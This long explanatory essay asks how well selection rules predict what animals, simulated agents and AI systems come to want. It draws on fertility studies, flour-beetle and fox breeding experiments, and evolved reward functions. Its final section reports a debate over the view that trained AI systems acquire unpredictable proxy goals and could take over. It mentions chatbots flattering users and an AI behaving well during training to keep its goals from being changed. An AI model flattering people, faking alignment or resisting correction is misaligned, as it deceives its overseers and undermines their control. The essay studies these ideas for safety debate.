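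Donald Symons argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that the number of children people have today is almost no evidence of how selection shaped their minds. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not it still does. The taste for sugar is an adaptation even if it now does people more harm than good. Useful traits also don't always correlate with having more offspring. Fever may help mammals fight infection, but the animals with the highest fevers may have the fewest young because they are the sickest.

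Symons was criticising anthropologists who studied customs by measuring their effect on reproduction. For example, Napoleon Chagnon had reported in 1988 that among the Yanomami, men who had killed someone had more children than other men of the same age. Paul Turke took this as evidence of an evolved strategy in which men seek a reputation for fierceness where that benefits them. Symons replied that the finding would fit almost any theory of the mind. Chagnon himself assumed only that people copy successful behaviour and pursue whatever their culture admires, and he would hardly have abandoned those assumptions if the killers had fathered fewer children.

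Robin Dunbar had suggested that very different customs might all follow from one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one raises to maturity. Symons thought no brain could work that way. A chess program that contained only the instruction to win would be useless, because it would have no way to pick the moves that lead to winning. A brain likewise needs many specific mechanisms, such as those for finding food, recognising faces and choosing mates, and none of them has reproduction as its goal. He also pointed out that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, because they have seen couples no richer than themselves raise very large families.

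On this view, Vining's evidence doesn't contradict someone who predicts only that people will want sex and status. But Symons goes too far if he means that counting children can't test anything. The low birth rate is good evidence against Dunbar's rule, and Symons uses it that way himself. An observer can also use his position only to list desires, not to predict how many children people with those desires will have.

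### Fewer children, better-off descendants

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals adjust their behaviour to local conditions, answered Vining differently, arguing that small families might leave the most descendants. As Ruth Mace points out in *When not to have another baby*, an animal that bred as fast as it could would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, time and money, and each extra child leaves less for the others. A couple with two well-educated children might eventually have more descendants than a couple with six poor ones.

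This works only if the advantage leads to more births at some point, as Collins notes in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*. Suppose one couple has two children and another has four. For the first couple to have as many great-grandchildren, its children and grandchildren must each have 41 percent more children than the second couple's do.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with unusually good records. They studied 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. They also knew the social position of each person's parents and how many children the parents had.

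People from small families got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more as adults. Family size mattered most if the parents were already well off. Some of these advantages reached the parents' great-grandchildren, but they were much weaker by then. The table shows how much of the variation in education each factor explained.

| Generation | Parents' social position | Parents' family size |
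|---|---|---|
| Their children | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Their grandchildren | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Their great-grandchildren | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Despite these advantages, descendants of small families didn't have more children, and after the first generation they were no more likely to survive or marry. Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many copies of each person's genes later generations would inherit. They took every living descendant, worked out how many more children someone of that age and sex could expect to have, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. A granddaughter who could expect two more children, for instance, would add 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. The total rose steadily with the number of children the person had, even in the largest families, yet people in the study had only 1.7 children on average.

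This is strong but not conclusive evidence that small families in modern Sweden don't maximise descendants. Family sizes weren't assigned at random, and couples who want many children may pass that wish on to their children. This would hide any harm that a large family did to the children's own chances of becoming parents. The estimate of future births also used the same national rates for rich and poor descendants.

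Defenders of the adaptive view could also argue that wealth helps a family's descendants survive disasters. James Boone and Karen Kessler (1999) proposed that high-status families might have fewer children in ordinary times but survive famines and epidemics better. Sweden has had no famine since 1915, so the Uppsala records can't rule this out. But the proposal doesn't explain why so many people have no children at all, since they have no descendants for their wealth to protect.

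Goodman and colleagues think Hillard Kaplan's theory fits the results better. Kaplan argued that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to help children survive and have families of their own. Modern economies reward years of expensive education, so parents keep investing in each child even though nearly all children now survive. Consistent with this, David Lawson and Ruth Mace (2010) report in *Optimizing Modern Family Size* that poorer and less educated mothers saw a second child as a greater economic burden than wealthier and better-educated mothers did, but that the reverse was true for every later child. If Kaplan is right, the desire for status, which the observer correctly predicted, is one of the reasons people have so few children.

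### Rich men and shrinking families

Vining's pattern is less general than it looked in 1986. In the Uppsala study, men from higher-status families had more children than men from poor ones, mainly because many of the poor men had none. Rosemary Hopcroft (2006) found that American men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes had fewer. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet (2008) found that richer men in Britain had more children, again largely because poor men were more often childless. In Sweden, Martin Kolk (2023) found that men born between 1940 and 1970 had more children if their lifetime income was higher. Among women, the relationship changed from clearly negative to slightly positive.

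*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used conscripts' test scores and compared brothers to allow for family background. Men with the lowest scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those with the highest scores had only 0.14 more. This suggests that failure lowers a man's chances of having children much more than great success raises them.

These findings partly support the observer's prediction about rich men. They don't show that rich men want larger families, because women may prefer to have children with men who earn well, and some fathers may work more once they have children to support. The effect is also smaller than the observer would expect, since a millionaire could afford to raise twenty children but is much more likely to have two or three.

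People of all incomes are having fewer children. Demographers usually measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The world rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. The UN Population Fund's 2026 report puts it at 2.2, according to the Philippine Star's *UN agency* (2026).

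In rich countries, each woman needs to have about 2.1 children on average for the population to replace itself. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, puts the figure for the whole world at about 2.2, partly because more children die in poor countries. The UN projects a rate of 2.23 for 2026, barely above that, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the true rate is probably already below replacement.

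Birth rates have recently fallen mainly in poor and middle-income countries, and mainly among women with less money and schooling, according to the abstract of a paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They find that none of the usual explanations accounts for this, and suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, though they admit this is a conjecture. If poorer women are now having fewer children too, a theory about the ambitions of the rich can't be the whole explanation.

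Economists struggle with this too. David Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, thought that perhaps the biggest challenge for any model of fertility was explaining why birth rates fell so far while living standards rose so much. An economist who knew only that children are expensive and that people like them might have expected richer people to have more of them.

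### Will people evolve to want children?

If people can now choose how many children to have, those who want many will leave more descendants than those who don't. If their children inherit this wish, it will become more common. When couples couldn't reliably prevent pregnancy, how much they wanted children may have had little effect on family size, so selection would have had little opportunity to remove differences in this wish. This fits a study of Danish twins by Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen (1999), which found that genetic differences had more influence on family size in periods when people could plan their families more deliberately.

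How quickly the wish for children would spread depends on how many children keep their parents' attitude. Suppose that one person in ten wants a large family and has three children on average, and that everyone else has 1.6. People marry others with the same attitude, and nobody from a small family switches to wanting a large one. The population then has 1.74 children per couple. Four generations later, it looks like this:

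| Children of large families who also want one | Share of people who want a large family | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 24% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.7 |

If every child keeps the parents' attitude, the average rises above the replacement level within about a century. If only half do, the group shrinks as a share of the population despite its high birth rate. At the start, the group needs to keep about 58 percent of its children to grow. The calculation is the same whether children inherit the attitude through genes or learn it at home. The Amish in North America have large families and keep most of their children in the community, and their numbers have grown quickly.

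Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added inherited differences in family size to the UN's population model. They found that birth rates in countries with low fertility would start to rise again, because people from large families would make up a growing share of the population. This projection assumes that children continue to resemble their parents as much as they have in recent generations. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled what happens when children also copy people outside their families. Resemblance between parents and children raised fertility in their model too, but low fertility could persist if new ways of life that go with small families kept appearing. Each new way of life attracts people from large families before selection can reduce its appeal.

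So far, culture seems to be changing faster than selection could change genes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted trends to 236 countries and found that fertility was still falling in 219 and levelling off in none. In the Philippines, it fell from 2.7 children per woman in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025. Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, cites a Chinese survey in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. Some of that rise may reflect greater willingness to admit it, but eleven years is too short for genetic change to explain the rest. The wish for children could still be heritable, since genes may affect which women in the same generation want them. But a gene that makes women want children in one decade might have little effect in the next.

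If selection does raise birth rates, it may do so without strengthening the wish for children, because it favours any heritable trait that leads to more births when contraception is available. Goodman and colleagues note that studies of modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. A woman might have her first child early because she longs for a baby, because she dislikes school, or because she is careless about taking the pill, and her descendants could inherit any of these traits.

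## Animals and simulated creatures selected under known rules

Anyone who explains a human desire by evolution has to reconstruct what selection favoured, and may get it wrong. Breeders and programmers know the selection rule because they decide which animals or programs reproduce, so their experiments can test how well that rule predicts what the creatures come to want.

### Why biologists expected restraint

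In the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that animals behave for the good of their species. The naturalist Konrad Lorenz, for example, argued this way without having studied in the field how the behaviour affected survival, according to the encyclopedia article *Group selection*. V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned the assumption into a theory in 1962, proposing that groups whose members held back from breeding had outlasted groups that bred without limit, ate all their food and starved.

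The difficulty is that selection within a group works against restraint. Suppose half the beetles in a jar of flour restrain themselves and raise 5 young each, while the rest raise 10. If the young take after their parents, the restrained beetles make up a third of the next generation and a fifth of the one after that. Unrestrained groups would have to die out very quickly to reverse this. Alan Rogers gives two more reasons for doubt in a University of Utah lecture: migration makes groups more alike, and groups often last for many generations, so selection between them is slow. He says most biologists doubt that selection between groups matters much in nature, but that in experiments with flour beetles it was stronger than the models predict.

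### Beetles that ate their young

Michael Wade reported the best known of those experiments in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). For each treatment he started 48 colonies of 16 adult beetles and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he took the founders of the next colonies from the smallest colonies, and in another from the largest. In a comparison treatment every colony supplied the founders of one new colony, so he favoured no size. He published a longer account in 1977.

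The treatments diverged within three or four generations, and at times the selected colonies differed from the comparison colonies by more than 200 percent. So selection between groups can work, at least when an experimenter applies it this strongly. But the beetles in the small colonies ate eggs and larvae rather than restraining their own reproduction.

Yudkowsky retold the experiment in a 2007 essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. He thinks biologists expected restraint because a kind person would choose it, and that natural selection doesn't favour solutions for being kind. This is probably part of the explanation, but there is also a more specific cause. Laying fewer eggs and eating other beetles' eggs both make a colony smaller. A beetle that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours, while one that eats others' eggs gets a meal and reduces the competition for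 its own young. Cannibalism could therefore spread within a colony while Wade was selecting for small colonies, but restraint could not.

Nobody selected for small size in the comparison colonies, but the average number of adults per colony still fell from over 200 to about 50 in nine rounds. Wade attributed the decline to selection among the individuals in each colony. An observer who knew only Wade's rule would have missed this second selection pressure.

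An observer who also knew about flour beetles could have done much better. Biologists had known for decades that these beetles eat their own eggs, so cannibalism was an obvious way for a colony to stay small. Slow development was another, because a beetle takes about a month to grow from egg to adult, and a colony whose young developed slowly would have had few adults on day 37. Wade's rule favoured any inherited difference that lowered the count on that day. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* gives the general principle that the response to group selection is proportional to the genetic differences between populations. The study found such differences in both population size and emigration in two species of flour beetle. To predict how a colony would become small, the observer would need to know how colonies already differed.

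Presumably no beetle wanted to live in a small colony, and even the cannibalism is weak evidence of what the beetles wanted. A beetle may eat more eggs because it finds them more rewarding, or because it wanders more and so comes across more of them.

### Foxes that seek out people

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting them directly for behaviour. He started with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters graded each fox at seven or eight months. Foxes with the lowest grade fled or bit, those in the middle let people stroke them but didn't respond, and those with the highest wagged their tails and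 whined. Only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females were bred. The experimenters didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited.

By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, who added a higher grade for them. These foxes made up 18 percent of the tenth generation and 35 percent of the twentieth, and by the late 1990s they were a large majority.

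An observer could easily have predicted that the foxes would become tamer, but it was less clear whether they would want human company. A fox can tolerate a hand because it isn't afraid or because it likes being stroked, and the original grades favoured both traits to some extent. The experimenters later responded to the foxes' behaviour by adding a grade that favoured those that sought people out, so an observer who had only the 1959 rule would not have known the full basis for selection.

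The observer would also have found it hard to predict how the change came about. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but Trut reports that the tame pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. The experimenters never selected for the age at which fear begins, but a later start helped foxes pass their test.

The experiment is most famous for its side effects. Inside Science's *Urban Foxes Are Starting to Resemble Domesticated Animals* lists spots of colour, curled tails and floppy ears, all of which are common in dogs. Biologists call the collection of traits that domestic animals are supposed to share the domestication syndrome. Trut compared how common some of them were in the tame foxes and in farm foxes from outside the experiment:

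| Trait | Other farm foxes | Tame foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White star on the head | 0.71% | 12.4% |
| Curled tail | 0.83% | 9.4% |
| Floppy ears | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| Short tail | 0.002% | 0.14% |

Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known change, were barely more common in the tame foxes, but the other differences were large. Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in 2014 that the traits go together because one group of cells in the embryo produces pigment cells, parts of the ears and face, and the glands that release adrenaline. Selecting for calm animals might also change the coat by reducing the supply of these cells. If so, an observer would need to know embryology to predict the white star.

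Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur long before he began his experiment. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought* includes a 1922 photograph of a Prince Edward Island farmer holding an apparently tame fox. These farmers may also have bred for spotted coats, according to Salon's *How foxes are domesticating themselves* (2020). Elinor Karlsson, one of Lord's co-authors, told Science News that the traits "were actually preexisting in the population". Trut disputes this, saying that fewer than 10 percent of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive.

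Lord and colleagues conclude that biologists have overstated the experiment's results and how widely the syndrome occurs. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' history but argues that their criteria for the syndrome are too restrictive.

Trut's own figures show that the traits existed outside the tame population, so the disagreement is about whether selection for tameness made them more common. It may have, but when only a few males father each generation, a trait can also become common by chance because a male that fathered many pups happened to have it. Breeding several separate lines for tameness would be a good way to test this, since chance would be unlikely to produce white stars in all of them. Without that test, the foxes are strong evidence that selection can change how an animal feels about people, but weaker evidence that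 it brings a predictable set of by-products.

The foxes' history also affects predictions about their behaviour. If the Canadian farmers had already kept the calmer animals, Belyaev started with more of the variation he needed than wild foxes would have had. An observer who assumed he started with wild foxes would probably have expected the change to take longer.

### An agent that has to drink before it can eat

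A programmer can go further than a breeder and try out thousands of possible tastes to find the one that leads to the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, did this with reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how to collect rewards. The reward function is the rule that assigns those rewards, and the programmer normally chooses it. Singh and colleagues instead defined the agent's fitness separately and searched for the best reward function, which they define as

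$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; E\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here *h* is everything that happens to an agent that spends its life learning from the reward function *r*, and *F* is the fitness it ends up with. *E* is the average over all the environments the agent might face. The best reward function, *r*\*, gives the highest average fitness.

Their first agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners change from one life to the next. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step and adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no points, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

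The agent has to find the water, drink, hurry to the food and eat until it becomes thirsty again. If the food is ten steps from the water, the agent has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of reaching it before thirst returns. If thirst returns first, it has to go back to the water.

One might expect the best reward function to reward eating and nothing else, since nothing else adds to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Many of them produced more fitness than any function that took account of hunger alone. The best one was this:

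| State of the agent | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

With these rewards, a hungry agent receives 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty (the difference between the first two rows), so it dislikes thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone included some such penalty. But only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the reward for relieving thirst was too large, the agent stayed well watered but didn't eat often enough. An observer who knew the rules of this world could have predicted that the agent should dislike thirst, but would have needed to run the simulation to learn how much.

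The penalty for thirst helps the agent learn much sooner that drinking is worthwhile. For each action in each state, the agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow. After every step, it adjusts this estimate towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the best next action. If only food is rewarding, the first meal raises only the estimate for eating, and each later trip raises the estimate for one step earlier. If the water is ten steps from the food, the agent may need about ten successful trips to learn that drinking is worthwhile. With the penalty, its rewards improve as soon as it drinks.

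An agent with unlimited time would need the penalty less, since this learning method eventually finds the best way to collect whatever is rewarding. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that a limited agent can achieve its designer's goals better if its own rewards differ from those goals. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about animals in their model, where a taste is useful only if it makes up for something the animal misjudges.

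The learner's limits also explain why being hungry has a negative reward even without thirst. The agent starts with all its estimates close to zero. If most of its experience brings slightly negative rewards, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. Reward functions that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suspect this is because they didn't encourage exploration in this way. An agent that started with much lower estimates wouldn't explore in response to the same slightly negative rewards. An observer who knew everything about the food and water could therefore still get the rewards wrong by misjudging how the agent learns.

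The last two rows of the table look odd, because being fed is worth twice as much to a thirsty agent as to one that is not. Singh and colleagues leave these rows out when they measure the thirst penalty, since the agent is so rarely fed. The difference may have no purpose. Someone who studied the agent without knowing this could easily invent a purpose for it, a mistake Gould and Lewontin warned about.

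### Opening empty boxes

In the second simulated world, food comes in two boxes, which stand in different corners in each life. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half open for one step. The agent has to eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step, and once closed it contains food again.

In one version, Singh and colleagues put no food in the boxes for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that time could directly add to its fitness. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they searched gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most times but only −0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based on hunger alone still had to learn, once food appeared, that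 opening boxes leads to food.

Anyone who watched only the first half of the agent's life would see that it likes opening empty boxes, for no apparent reason. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity in animals. An observer could predict the preference from the agent's origins, but only if they knew that earlier generations had found food in the boxes later in life. If the boxes had always stayed empty, opening them would never have increased fitness.

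These experiments probably make the observer's task look easier than it is. The researchers searched every reward function on their list and took the best, whereas evolution can stop at one that is good enough. They also decided what the agent could find rewarding. The drinking agent could not have found movement or a particular corner rewarding, because its rewards depended only on hunger and thirst. In nature, the observer would first have to work out which rewards were possible.

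### Creatures that inherit their standards

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already simulated creatures whose tastes evolved without anyone scoring the creatures or choosing the best ones. They presented the work at a conference in 1990 and published it in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the simulation in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The creatures moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and a creature with enough energy could copy itself or mate with a neighbour.

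Each creature had two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The first network rated how good the creature's present situation was. It might, for example, give a high rating to being near food. Its weights were inherited from the parents and never changed during the creature's life. The second network controlled the creature's actions, and it started with inherited weights that changed through learning. If the first network's rating had risen since the last step, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

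Populations that could both evolve and learn survived the longest on average. Those that could only learn lasted almost as long, while those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

Ackley and Littman then looked at how the genes varied within populations that both evolved and learned. In the early generations, nearly all the creatures had similar genes for judging food, while their genes for acting around food varied. A newborn didn't know how to reach food and could learn only if it recognised that being near food was good, so creatures without this standard presumably starved.

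Later the pattern reversed, and the creatures had similar genes for approaching food but varied in how they judged it. Creatures that approached food from birth had less need to judge it good, so selection did less to preserve that judgement. Ackley and Littman explain this by the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn, because learning keeps alive the creatures in which the necessary mutations can appear. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the result or measured the effect's strength.

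An observer would have to know how long the population had been evolving. Early on, the observer could predict what the creatures found good but not how a newborn would behave. Later, the observer could predict that a newborn would approach food, but not that it would judge food to be good. If the creatures then moved to a world where approaching food no longer worked, those that judged different things to be good would presumably learn to behave differently. Ackley and Littman also simulated one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

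Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way to judge how its actions affect its fitness, much as pain warns of injury. This way of judging has to evolve together with the behaviour it judges. In their simulations, it didn't always become accurate.

Kevin Kelly tells a related story about Ackley in *Out of Control*. Ackley noticed that his evolved creatures were not using some of the resources in their world, so he rewrote their genes by hand. The new creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and he doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Ackley had trouble predicting what would do well in this world even though he had written its rules.

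### The same world, different tastes

More recent simulations test more directly whether the conditions of selection determine what a creature wants. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya simulated foragers that inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations and learn from those rewards during their lives. Creatures with more energy live longer and have more offspring. Food provides energy, and movement uses it. An observer who knew this would predict that the creatures would come to like food and slightly dislike moving.

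As predicted, creatures that started with random rewards evolved to find food rewarding. Some rewards for movement became slightly negative, as the observer would expect, but others became strongly positive. The strongly positive rewards surprised Kanagawa and Doya, because a creature that enjoys moving for its own sake can be too active and waste energy. When they added poor and poisonous foods, the reward for normal food still evolved reliably, but the rewards for less important foods were unstable.

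So the observer was right about what mattered most for survival and unreliable about what mattered less, roughly as one would expect if selection is weak where a mistake does little harm. The human cases fit this fairly well, since it was easy to predict that people would like sugar but hard to predict that they would like it cold. But the creatures in question are simple and have few possible tastes, and animals with more complicated brains may have many more tastes that selection barely affects.

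Rewards may also change within a lifetime. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes simulated creatures that revise their own reward functions as they learn. They gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but proved harmful, and they adjusted to new objects in their world. To predict a creature's current rewards, an observer would need to know how it revises them and what has happened to it so far.

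## AI systems trained for known objectives

Developers know much more about the origins of an AI system than biologists know about the origins of people. Developers have the data the system learned from and the rule used to score it, and they can repeat the training with one thing changed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers still can't predict what a system will want once it has more options than it had in training.

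A large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text. Its weights start out random, and no one writes preferences into the program by hand at any stage. After each batch of training text, gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's output. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of human writing, so that it learns to predict the next word. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

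### The argument in steps

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement goes roughly like this:

1. Gradient descent strengthens whatever inner mechanism most easily produces behaviour that scores well, whether or not the developers had that mechanism in mind.
2. Several aims fit the same training record. An answer that helps a user and an answer that makes the user say it helped usually get the same rating.
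3. The system therefore acquires proxies, as squirrels acquired an urge to hide nuts.
4. When the system becomes more intelligent and has more options, pursuing the proxies no longer achieves what the developers rewarded, just as sex no longer leads to children for people who use contraception.
5. Nobody can work out in advance which proxies the system will have, or what it would make if it could satisfy them fully.
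6. A world of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy them, so a powerful enough system would leave no room for us.

The human case supports some of these steps better than others. People do have proxies that no longer serve fitness, but an observer could have predicted several of them, including the tastes for sugar, sex and status. Human evolution provides no direct evidence about whether the world an AI would most prefer would contain people.

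Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example from present-day AI. Companies rewarded chatbots for answers that users liked, and the chatbots now flatter people, including some who are losing touch with reality. The supplement compares this to the squirrel's compulsion and adds that theorists had predicted it for decades. If they had, the example fits poorly with the claim that nobody can work out the proxies in advance, because someone who knew only that approval earned rewards could have identified this one.

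### Would it apply to our descendants?

In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mainly objects that the argument proves too much, because it applies to any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. Future creatures can be divided into a small "us" and a much bigger "them". If we can't predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful than us, the argument implies that they will kill us and that we should stop them from existing.

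Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it will change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He thinks culture also changes human values fairly quickly and makes people quite pliable.

Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but people who understand engines and want a car to run may still be able to change its design without ruining it. Random changes to the blueprint will break it. In his view, fun and other valuable things will survive if creatures who love them deliberately make more creatures who love them too.

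Hanson then asked whether informed changes are more feasible for human descendants than for AI. The engine comparison doesn't settle that, because AI developers also make deliberate changes. The dispute is over whether they know enough to make good ones. Human values have changed a lot over the last thousand years, mostly without anyone designing the changes, and people still love their children. Yudkowsky could answer that human genes hardly changed in that time, so each generation started with nearly the same tastes as the one before. AI systems don't inherit those genes, although they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

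Another reader suggested that human societies tend to change in ways people would approve of on reflection, whereas a very capable AI might realise it was in training and behave well whatever its goals, to stop training from changing them. Gradient descent would then not favour good goals over bad ones. This could happen, but only if the AI had long-term goals and understood its situation before training had shaped those goals.

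Hanson also doubts that a system's training tells us nothing about what it will want. A reader objected that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable. Hanson replied that predicting broad features would be enough, because developers could then build AIs with broad features they liked.

Whether he is right depends on how much the ranking matters once the taste has been predicted correctly. A system that reliably enjoys human company might, with enough power, prefer an artificial substitute that triggers this enjoyment more strongly. Yudkowsky once guessed that a system trained to predict people might come to like tiny things that count as human but are easier to predict. The developers would then have predicted the taste correctly but still got a terrible result. But this assumes that the system would pursue its favourite thing at the expense of nearly everything else, which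 most people with a favourite food don't do.

### What evolution couldn't change

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who in 2023 put the chance of disaster at about 5 percent, thinks evolution is simply a bad comparison. He distinguishes three levels at which any learner works:

| What it does | In people | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
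| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of the brain | Activity of the network |

Natural selection changes the genome, which builds a learner and gives it a reward system. Selection can't adjust the connections in an individual's brain, and most of what people learn is lost when they die unless they have taught it to others. Gradient descent changes an AI system's weights directly, using data and rewards that developers choose.

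Pope thinks the ice cream example has misled people. An ancient human and a modern one are separate learners with similar genomes who grew up in different surroundings. The modern one ate ice cream, found it rewarding and came to want more. An AI system that encounters something new after training is a single learner, so Pope expects its behaviour to change less. The only lesson he takes from ice cream is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing things they don't want. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use reward functions that are themselves learned, and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

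He also points out that human ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not make them want it. A language model learns about honesty and kindness from human writing, and training could attach its motives to those concepts. This is an advantage over evolution, but a limited one, because it is possible to understand a value without pursuing it, as con artists do with honesty.

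Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doesn't find the comparison with evolution useful either. He instead imagines a designer called Ev, who sets out 100,000 years ago to make humans with high inclusive fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them on the savannah, makes adjustments, and then leaves them alone until today. Byrnes thinks much of what she found would surprise her. People care about horoscopes and tattoos, and they explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them.

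This version avoids Pope's objection because it compares AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime. But many of Ev's surprises concern outcomes. She gave people curiosity, and someone exploring a video game is still curious. Ozempic is a harder case for her, since people are using some of their desires to weaken another. The comparison also depends on Ev leaving people alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes thinks some AIs will probably act for themselves without people knowing or approving the details, but developers who kept checking and retraining their systems would be in a better position than Ev.

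A similar disagreement concerns the eradication of smallpox. One commenter argued that abstract drives such as altruism and the fear of death don't specify any particular behaviour, so they can suddenly lead to new acts, such as eradicating a disease. Another replied that people in the distant past would have easily understood the story and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. Both points seem right, since someone who had correctly predicted altruism would not have foreseen vaccination campaigns but would probably have been pleased by them.

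### Breeding instead of evolution

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because developers deliberately shape it. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the range of situations people face now. If the friendliest and cleverest of them carefully continued the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

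Belyaev's foxes support this, since people selected them for tameness and they became tame. Another writer points to dogs, most of which rarely attack people unprovoked, but doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might replace its owners with artificial ones that loved it more and had more time to play.

A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking only for himself, responded with an analogy to tigers. Tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Hunting favoured fur that was hard for prey to see, even if it was conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. He thinks AI training likewise controls only what developers test and lets everything else vary. Even dog breeders, who start with an animal whose traits they know, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

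One critic, who agrees that AI is extremely dangerous, thinks this reply treats every mechanism that passes the tests as equally likely. Gradient descent tends to find simple mechanisms, so anyone making the reply has to argue that the simplest mechanism that fits the data is a bad one. For this critic, the difficulty is that nobody knows which data would produce the behaviour we want. That seems a better framing, because researchers can test it by changing the data and seeing what a system learns.

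### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in other places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

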